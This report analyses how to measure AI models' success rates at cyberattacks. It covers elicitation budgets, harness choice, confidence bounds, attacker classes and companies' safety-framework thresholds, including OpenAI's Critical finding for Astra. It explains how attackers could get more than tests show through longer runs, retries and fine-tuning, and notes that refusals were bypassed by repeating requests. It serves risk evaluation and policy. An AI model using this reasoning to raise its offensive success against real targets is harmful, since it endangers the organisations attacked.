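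The expert method counts even a perfect first choice as only a 50 percent chance, so a model that needs no help over 20 steps gets an estimated success rate of about one in a million. In the later tests, one task was to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The model succeeded in 96 percent of full runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4 percent. On a chemistry calculation, the true rate was 58 percent and the estimate was 0.2 percent. The method may be useful for measuring how much help a model needs, but its results can't be read as success rates.

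The same researchers tried having the expert count how many of the proposed actions make progress, then continue from the best one. If 3 out of 10 actions make progress, the step counts as having a 30 percent chance of success. This gave 98 percent on the doubling task but only 24 percent on the chemistry calculation. The method assumes that a model never recovers from an action the expert rejects, which becomes less true as models get better at correcting their mistakes. It also assumes that the model is as likely to succeed after the best action as after the others.

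The researchers concluded that only full runs were reliable enough for critical decisions. They tested older models on tasks with true success rates of 1 percent or more. Checking an estimate of one in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of runs, which these methods are meant to avoid.

#### Extrapolation

Evaluators can also extend a trend from many runs, as Kazdan and colleagues do to predict coverage at high numbers of tries. For a task the model has never solved, their forecast depends mostly on how the model did on other tasks, and it will be too high if the model can't solve the task at all.

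Evaluators might also extrapolate from shorter runs to longer ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model went from 10 to 15 percent when the limit rose from 10 million to 20 million tokens, an evaluator might forecast 20 percent at 40 million. That forecast would be too high if the curve flattened first, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that it did flatten for every model on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI is working on forecasts from runs that use less compute but still lists whether they are feasible as an open question.

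### Why an attacker may do better than the test

A limit on each run can make an upper bound on the success rate badly misleading. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a 10-million-token limit could have run it thousands of times and reported a tiny upper bound, even if an attacker with a higher limit could succeed in a few tries.

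Token limits cut off long tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. AISI found that a task that takes a person one minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. In its work with Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed.

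An attacker could easily afford a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In AISI's example, a model's success rate might rise from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

But the longer runs may cost more per success. If the cost is proportional to the token limit, a 2-million-token run costs 40 cents and each success costs $8, compared with $33 for the longer runs. An attacker who can retry freely might prefer 25 short runs, which cost $10 in total and have a 72 percent chance of at least one success if each run has a 5 percent chance. But if the 5 percent comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, only the long runs will help with the rest. A spy with one chance would also choose the long run. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost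 per success at several limits. It usually falls at first, because longer runs produce more successes, then rises as runs that won't succeed continue for longer.

Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Wei reports that an attacker could spend about $36 on computing power, equivalent to eight hours on one high-end chip, and raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by over 40 percent over the baseline. The methods included the retries and rewritten instructions described earlier, longer runs, and further training of the model on its own successes. If a 2 percent rate improved by the same proportion, it would become 2.8 percent, and at $20 an attempt the cost per success would fall from $1,000 to $714. The first success would save more than the $36 spent. However, the challenges were simpler than a real intrusion, and the gain may not be the same elsewhere.

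Testers can reduce this gap by trying several harnesses. On FrontierCyber, Irregular reports the success rate of the best-performing harness. This is closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve, though it can be slightly too high, since the best harness in a small sample may have been partly lucky. Counting refusals as failures can also make a model seem less capable than it is. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request.

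Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when every test can miss an ability. They arrange tests by the level of danger they can detect and take the highest level a model passes as the estimate. Since a model can fail a test of something it can do, but in their model never passes a test of something it can't, the estimate is always at or below the truth. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, the chance of missing that a model has passed a threshold by a distance x is:

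chance of missing it = exp(−r × x)

With r = 2, a model one level above the threshold has a 14 percent chance of going unnoticed, and the average estimate is half a level too low. Better tests around the threshold would shorten the delay. The assumption that tests never overestimate a model's capability simplifies the mathematics, but it is doubtful for cyberattacks, where the test environment can be much easier than a real target.

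### Why an attacker may do worse

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. The models also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy was much better protected, with automatic security software on its machines and a design that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed. It still had no security team to detect and respond to intruders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal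 systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The next version will test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start inside.

The lack of defenders makes it hard to compare even the two models that never failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per success, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If, for example, a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 45 percent chance of remaining unnoticed for 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra would have an 11 percent chance of remaining unnoticed for 42.6 hours. A spy could therefore value the two models very differently, even though both had a success rate of 100 percent. A criminal with many targets would care more about the median costs, which are both low at $168 and $429.

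AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. This is right about the models' abilities, because better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve their performance on the same range. But a real company could be harder to attack if it has an alert security team, or easier if it has old, forgotten servers, so 74 percent, the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval, isn't necessarily a minimum success rate against real companies.

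Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems that kept their usual defences and found that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular's tests use more realistic software than AISI's, but each challenge covers less of an attack. Neither set of tests measures how often a model would break into a defended company unnoticed.

### Task length at lower reliability

Many evaluators now summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability. METR uses 50 percent for its main figure. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks, which would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. AISI prefers 80 percent for its cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late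 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

A 50 percent horizon is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a model to do useful work. An attacker who is content with one success in 50 can attempt much longer tasks. AISI estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If h is the 50 percent horizon and s is the steepness of the curve, the horizon at success rate p is:

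horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/s)

The table uses an invented model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with a gradual curve (s = 1) | Horizon with a steep curve (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| 2% | 196 hours | 28 hours |

Both curves have the same 50 percent horizon, but the tasks at which the model has a 2 percent chance of success would take an expert about five working weeks on the gradual curve and less than four working days on the steep one. Publishing only the 50 percent horizon therefore leaves out how long a task the model can complete at low success rates, which is what matters most to a patient attacker.

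Longer attempts also cost more. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires is proportional to its length raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A 196-hour task is 49 times as long as a four-hour one, so it would take about 15 to 49 times as many tokens. If an attempt at the four-hour task costs $10, each success costs $20 on average. At 196 hours, each success would cost between about $7,600 and $24,500. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a criminal group might be able to, and a state certainly could.

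Time horizons at 2 percent success are much less certain than those at 50 or 80 percent. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can't show where its success rate starts to fall. A curve fitted to shorter tasks may also predict a small chance of success at a long task that the model can't do at all. To publish a 2 percent horizon with much confidence, evaluators would need longer tasks and many runs of each.

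The token limit affects the horizon as well. For the best models, AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 percent horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the success rate and token limit used to measure it.

### Reporting results, including unsolved tasks

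For each task, evaluators should publish the number of attempts and successes, a confidence interval, and the reason they stopped testing. A tester who runs a task until the first success, then divides one by the number of attempts, will, on average, report 8 percent for a model whose true rate is 2 percent, because lucky early successes raise the average a lot.

AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so readers can tell whether failures came from a weak model or a restricted test. Plotting the success rate against budget would be even better, because it shows whether the rate was still rising when the test ended. Evaluators should also describe the harnesses they tried, any help from experts, the access the model had at the start, and what defenders could have done. If they used milestones, they should report the success rate for each one separately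 from the rate for full runs.

Evaluators should report unsolved tasks in the same detail as solved ones. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of FrontierCyber's challenges unsolved. If it failed ten runs on each, its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 26 percent. Evaluators should also report how far the failed runs got, since a human attacker might be able to supply a missing last step.

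The total spent without a success is especially useful, because it puts a lower limit on the expected cost per success. If n runs at c dollars each all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3 / n, so each success costs at least n × c / 3. With B as the total spent:

lowest plausible cost per success ≈ B / 3

A tester who spends $2 without success can conclude only that a success probably costs more than 67 cents. If the tester spends $10,000 without success, that lower bound rises to about $3,300. These bounds apply to the harness and run limit the tester used, and a better harness could make a success cheaper.

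To show that an attack is unprofitable, an evaluator therefore has to spend about three times what a success is worth to the attacker. That means $1,500 of failed runs for a fraud worth $500, but $30 million for a theft worth $10 million, which is far more than AISI or Irregular spends on a typical task. Repeated failures can show that a model is of little use to petty criminals, but showing the same for an attacker who would pay millions for one success would cost too much.

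## How current safety frameworks treat actors and success rates

AI companies decide what to do about a model by comparing evidence, such as measured success rates and costs, with the thresholds in their safety frameworks. The table compares thresholds for cyberattacks. The OpenAI rows come from the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still applied that framework's definition of Critical in September 2026. The other rows use the wording that Jackson and colleagues recorded in January 2026. Anthropic and Google have since updated their frameworks, so their rows show earlier wording.

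| Company and level | Attacker | Money and time | Targets | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or flaws useful in real operations | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | Not stated | Hardened targets, including many critical systems | Exploits must work, but no rate |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
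| Google, version 3.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No rate, but refers to expected harm |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Not stated | Includes critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or a "well-resourced" expert | No figure | Major flaws, or hardened targets | Not stated |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderate skill, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Not stated | New, high-value flaws | Not stated |
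| Meta | Not stated | Far below black-market prices, or a short time | Fully patched company networks, popular software, fraud victims | "Reliable" exploitation, but no rate |
| Magic, Critical | An expert, or a talented undergraduate | A tenfold cost cut for the expert; three months and $1 million for the undergraduate | Includes critical infrastructure | A "substantial chance" |

Microsoft and Amazon describe the attacker mainly by skill, which is a poor proxy for how much money the attacker has. Two people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking might have $100 and $1 million, and the second could afford 10,000 times as many attempts. None of these thresholds specifies whether the attacker can retry, or what the attacker loses by failing besides the money spent on the attempt.

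Google's wording comes closest to expected harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success, so a model with a low success rate could qualify if enough people used it. But the threshold has no figure for "severe", so outsiders can't check whether a model has reached it. Jackson and colleagues classify it as a threshold for highly skilled attackers, although the wording they quote doesn't mention them.

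Anthropic's old threshold covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", regardless of who carried them out. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Jackson and colleagues, its cyber risk tiers take account of how new, persistent and automated an attack is.

OpenAI is much more specific about attackers in biology than in cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in biology if it meaningfully helps "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. A model can reach the Critical level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI measures the help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI improves. Amazon instead compares a model with whatever research and tools are publicly available,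 so a strong open-weight model could raise the baseline and make the next model's uplift look small.

### Wording that depends on resources

The 2024 policy of Magic, a small AI developer, gives the most detailed description of an attacker's resources. Under one of its tests, a model is too dangerous if it gives a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Under another, a model is too dangerous if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold.

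The budget makes it possible to estimate the success rate the threshold implies. Suppose "substantial" means 50 percent, each attempt costs $1,000 and attempts are independent. The undergraduate can afford 1,000 attempts, so a success rate of 0.07 percent is enough. But if defenders have a 10 percent chance of detecting each attempt, and detection ends the operation, the undergraduate needs a success rate of about 10 percent. Magic's wording is compatible with both figures, even though it is more specific than any other company's.

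Meta's 2025 framework compares the cost of using a model with what criminals already pay. Its scenarios include automatically breaking into a well-protected company and running long frauds for "significantly less" than equivalent services cost on the black market. The comparison makes sense for criminals, because someone who can already hire a hacker for $1,000 gains little from a model that does the same job for $900. It is less useful for attacks that nobody sells, or for a spy who wouldn't trust a hired criminal.

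Under the framework, Meta also assesses whether the model can exploit flaws "reliably", which can conflict with the cost comparison. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts at $20 each isn't reliable in the ordinary sense, but each success costs $1,000 on average. If the equivalent service costs $5,000, the model passes the cost test and arguably fails the reliability test. Meta could remove the conflict by assessing the cost per success, including failed attempts.

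Jackson and colleagues listed the Magic and Meta thresholds among companies' current policies in January 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so the listing isn't enough evidence that either threshold is still in force in December.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. It would have been easier to test than "removes existing bottlenecks", but it would have treated all operators alike, including those whose main obstacle was not time.

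OpenAI considers the attacker and the cost when it chooses which categories of danger to track, such as cybersecurity. A danger must be "net new", meaning that without advanced AI the same attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or for the same cost. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, however, include neither the attacker nor the cost.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach.

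The new document divides cyber risk into three tiers, which OpenAI describes as "measurable thresholds" although they contain no numbers. The third repeats the definition of Critical. The second resembles High but specifies a type of attacker, requiring that the model give substantial uplift to "small organizations". Its examples include "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery", which covers both criminals who want many successes and spies who want to avoid exposure. This is the closest OpenAI comes to requiring a success rate.

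The two documents also set different levels of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A $5 billion theft, for example, would exceed the newer document's level but fall far below that of the *Preparedness Framework*.

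The words "single incident" could exclude the attacks for which low success rates matter most. If criminals use a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses total $2 billion, but it isn't clear whether this is one incident or 200,000. The High level in the *Preparedness Framework* handles such cases better, because the risks it is based on include a larger volume of existing attacks.

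### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard for a company that wants to show a model is safe, because one success in a hundred attempts would be enough to disprove a claim that the model can't do something, though it might not persuade anyone that the model can do it dependably. OpenAI gave much more evidence for its positive finding on September 1.

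A model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed Astra using automated benchmarks, its own experts and tests by Irregular. The table shows some of the results and how each test counts success.

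| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, analysing 262 programs without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% | Best of four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench, breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Recovering a hidden flag |
| CyScenarioBench, ten long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | At least one success |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% | Share of attempts |

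On CyScenarioBench, the nine scenarios Astra solved at least once are the relevant result for attackers who can keep trying, while the 59 percent figure is relevant for those with a single chance. OpenAI's decision didn't depend on which result it used, because Astra did much better than its predecessor on both.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how generous scoring can hide how often a single attempt succeeds. The benchmark has 41 known flaws and gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. If every attempt had an independent 56 percent chance of success, a model would have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra's true rate is probably higher, since it scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning effort. But a spy can't determine from the score alone how often the first attempt would work.

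OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

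#### The expert-led demonstrations

The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra found several new flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

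OpenAI doesn't report how many times it ran these tests or what they cost, so readers can't calculate a success rate or a cost per success. The omission matters less for this kind of attack than it would for others, because an attacker can develop one working exploit for a popular browser in private and then use it against many targets. Suppose each attempt cost $10,000 and one in fifty worked. The exploit would cost $500,000 on average, which a state or a large criminal group could afford but almost no individual could. A model that succeeded once in fifty attempts should therefore probably count as Critical too, at least if attackers with that much money could use it freely.

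The number of systems is harder to judge than the number of attempts. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes two expert-led successes in detail. Irregular's tests add attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases using previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. With only seven challenges, a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. Whether Astra met the definition also depends partly on what "hardened" means, and the framework doesn't define it.

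#### Where actors and costs came in

OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical doesn't refer to any particular attacker, but OpenAI did consider attackers when it designed the safeguards. Its experts analyzed three catastrophe scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars of damage. For each one, they asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need, considering both well-resourced groups and smaller operations.

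The evidence included cost per success, which Irregular estimated was about a third as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had not set a cost per success at which a model would count as Critical, so the estimate could only support a conclusion reached on other grounds.

OpenAI accounts for an attacker's budget when it tests whether people can talk a model into giving harmful help. In one test, an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes as n grows. It could report dangerous capabilities the same way, with a curve showing how often the model completes an attack within a given budget.

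The decision also tested OpenAI's commitment to its own procedure. The April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 under the old definition, with safeguards it had worked out for that model, and doesn't appear to have published a new definition by early December. The safeguards may well be adequate, but nobody outside the company could have known in advance which safeguards the Critical level would require.

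### What reviewers found missing

Jackson and colleagues criticise cyber thresholds for treating risk as yes-or-no, without probabilities. A company must make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model, so some cutoff is unavoidable. Their stronger criticism is that companies don't publish the estimates behind the cutoff, so nobody can tell how close a model came or revise the answer when a success costs half as much. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating these risks with Bayesian networks, a kind of probability model.

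They also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and to thresholds that don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A company that tests the model on its own may miss what an expert could do with it. They worry that companies concentrate on spectacular new attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in common ones. Much of the earlier evidence on fraud supports this, because a small fall in the cost of each conversation can let attackers reach millions of new targets without any new method.

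*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54 percent.

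Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express this as a probability and a severity of harm, then choose measurable warning signs that show when a model is approaching it. A success rate could be one of those signs, but without a stated tolerance a company cannot decide whether a rate of 2 percent is too high.

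These scores measure how closely the documents follow one approach to risk management, which the reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. They also measure what companies write down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and the field is young, so the 34 percent shouldn't be read as a measure of how safe Anthropic's models are. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust, because readers can check that the thresholds above contain few numbers.

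### The case for expert judgement

Developers have good reasons not to tie a threshold to a single test score. OpenAI says its automated tests measure only proxies for danger. A poor result on some tests can help rule out a capability, but a good result doesn't prove that the model has it, so OpenAI bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

The Astra tests support this argument. OpenAI retired two benchmarks it had used for the High cyber level because models had become too good at them. It also found the public grader for another benchmark unreliable and had to improve it. A threshold set as a fixed score on any of these tests would soon have needed rewriting.

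OpenAI bases the cutoffs for its High-level biology tests on the performance of human experts. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the cutoff was 80 percent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63 percent if refusals counted as failures and 90 percent if they counted as successes, so the result depended on which figure better measured Astra's capability. OpenAI chose the more cautious figure, 90 percent, and treated Astra as High in biology, with three of the four tests above their cutoffs.

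Developers also keep some details out of public frameworks because they might help an attacker. OpenAI based its biological safeguards partly on three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, which it showed to trusted outsiders but did not publish for this reason. The risk is a strong reason to withhold a pathogen or a method, but a much weaker reason to withhold an attacker's budget, from which a criminal group would learn nothing new.

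These arguments support using expert judgement to assess evidence more than they support leaving the attacker out of the threshold. A company could say it is concerned about a group with $100,000 and a thousand possible targets, then let its experts decide which tests show what such a group could do. If a benchmark became too easy, the company could replace it without changing the threshold. Outsiders would still have to trust the experts, but they would know what question the experts had answered.

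### What the law requires

Neither the EU code of practice nor California's law on advanced AI seems to require developers to specify attackers or success rates. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the EU code must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria for risk management, and California requires large developers to publish one. Jackson and colleagues interpret the California law as also requiring measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules, and the document doesn't specify an attacker's budget or a success rate. This is one company's reading of its obligations, and a regulator or court could disagree.

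California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may discourage companies from making precise commitments. If a company commits to stronger safeguards once a success costs less than $1,000, anyone with the test results can check whether it kept that commitment. It is much harder to show that a company broke a commitment to act on "substantial" uplift.

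## Setting thresholds for each class of actor

A company could name the attackers it is worried about and still leave its experts to judge the evidence. It would work out how often a model must succeed to be useful to each class of actor, then test whether the model succeeds that often. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the actor classes and estimate each one's budget, number of targets, payoffs and failure cost.
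2. Calculate the success rate each class needs. For criminals who want a profit, this is the break-even rate. For an actor with one target, it is the rate that gives a good enough chance of success before the money runs out or the defenders notice.
3. Measure the model's success rate and its confidence interval.
4. Compare the measured rate and its upper bound with the rate each class needs.
5. Apply the safeguards that the company chose in advance for each result.

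Each class of actor needs its own threshold because a model adds to what an attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's money, skills and equipment to a partly built ladder. A few extra rungs from a model may be enough for a state that has most of its ladder in place, but useless to a novice who has very little of it. CSIS wants evaluators to test what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

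### Describing the attackers

RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of five operational capacity (OC) levels in 2024. Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, used it to build their nine models of cyberattacks.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | SaferAI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud |
| OC2 | One to three people | About $10,000 | Data theft; selling access to other criminals |
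| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals working for several months | Up to $1 million | Knocking services offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | No figure | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | A top state unit on a top-priority operation | No figure | Espionage against a weapons maker |

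If attackers spent their whole budgets on $20 attempts at one target, an OC1 attacker could afford 50 attempts, an OC2 attacker 500 and an OC3 attacker 50,000. To have an even chance of succeeding at least once, they would need success rates of 1.4 percent, 0.14 percent and 0.0014 percent per attempt. Real attackers have other expenses, but because these rates differ by up to a thousandfold, a single threshold for "cyberattackers" may mean little.

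RAND's scale combines money, skill and staff into one level, which doesn't suit attackers who have a lot of one and little of another. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars but failed with biological weapons, while a government scientist acting alone might have the skill but very little money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead rates attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

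None of the six attributes covers how many targets an attacker would accept, what it hopes to gain or what it would lose by failing. A ransomware gang with 5,000 acceptable victims and a spy team with one could have the same profile. Evaluators need to add this information before they can calculate a success rate.

### What 2 percent gives each actor

The table gives the chance of at least one success against a single target, using the earlier example of a model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts at $20 each. The third column assumes that attempts are independent, that the success rate never changes and that the actor can recognise a success. The fourth uses the wide spread of success rates described earlier, in which the average is 2 percent but half of all targets have a rate below 1 in 7,500. The last column assumes that attempts are independent but real targets are ten times as hard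 as the test.

| Actor | Attempts | 2%, independent | 2% on average, wide spread | 0.2%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $100 | 5 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Group with $10,000 | 500 | over 99.9% | 38% | 63% |
| Spy service facing 10% detection per attempt | Until success or detection | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| Actor with one try | 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

The group's near certainty of success is the figure most sensitive to variation between targets, because it depends on hundreds of retries and attempts on some targets almost never succeed. The group can avoid this problem by trying 500 different firms once each, which should produce about ten successes. If the true success rate is a tenth of the estimate, the other three actors lose roughly nine-tenths of their chances, while the group is affected least because it can make up much of the difference with more attempts.

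Two other changes would hurt the group more. If it can't tell which attempt worked and can use only one result, picking at random gives it a 2 percent chance, the same as a single try. If the target's defenders notice 10 percent of attempts and shut the group out when they do, its chance falls to 17 percent, the same as the spy service's. A hobbyist who learns from mistakes does a little better than the table suggests. If each failure makes the next attempt a tenth more likely to succeed, five attempts give a 12 percent chance of success.

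### From the rate an actor needs to a decision

Suppose the 2 percent figure comes from 2 successes in 100 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 7 percent. The company must also decide what chance of success would make the model useful to each actor. The choices below are only examples.

| Actor | Useful if the actor has | Rate needed | Comparison with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
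| Hobbyist with $100 | An even chance | 13% | Above the upper bound |
| Group with $10,000 | A 90% chance | 0.5% | Below the measured rate |
| Spy service | A one-in-three chance | 5% | Between the measured rate and the upper bound |
| Actor with one try | An even chance | 50% | Above the upper bound |

The model has crossed the group's threshold, so the company should add safeguards that make repeated attempts harder, such as identity checks and monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. The company needs no new safeguards for the hobbyist or the actor with one try, but it should repeat the calculation when prices fall or better tools appear.

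The company can't yet rule out that the model is useful to the spy service. It could treat the threshold as crossed or run more tests. Another 200 runs would cost $4,000 and, if the success rate stayed at 2 percent, would lower the upper bound to about 4.3 percent, below the 5 percent the spy service needs. More testing doesn't always give a clear answer. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

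For people who will attempt an attack however poor their chances, the company has to consider how many there are and how much harm a success would do.

### Adding up the harm

A company can estimate the harm a model adds by calculating it for each class and adding the results:

added harm = sum over classes of attackers × (successes each with the model − successes each without it) × damage per success

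The table uses the same 2 percent model, and all its other figures are invented. Hobbyists stop after one success, while groups use their whole budget.

| Class | Attackers per year | Successes each without the model | Successes each with it | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 10,000 | 0 | 0.096 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 5 | 10 | $100,000 | $100 million |
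| Spy services | 20 | 0.15 | 0.167 | $50 million | $17 million |
| Insiders with one try | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | $1 million | $10 million |

The model adds about $132 million in damage a year, and criminal groups account for three-quarters of it. Spy services do $167 million of damage with the model but would have done $150 million without it, so the model adds $17 million. Hobbyists add the least, although they outnumber everyone else. Each insider has only a 2 percent chance of success, far below the 50 percent given in the previous table as the level at which the model becomes useful to them, but there are a thousand insiders, so together they add $10 million.

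This calculation leaves out people who attack only because the model exists. They need their own row, with zero in the column for successes without the model.

### SaferAI's estimate for one class

Murray and colleagues carried out this kind of calculation with real data. Their most detailed example covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in internet-facing software. They first estimated the yearly damage without AI:

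10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4 percent success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

The estimate starts with about 700 criminal teams that rent ransomware from larger groups and narrows them by size, target and method to ten gangs. Each gang could make about 150 attempts a year based on its staffing, 350 based on past successes, or 400 based on the income it would need to stay together, and the estimate uses 200. The success rate is the product of nine steps with chances of 50 to 90 percent each, such as getting in, spreading through the network and locking the files. The $0.8 million loss per victim consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, averaged over all victims, including those who don't pay.

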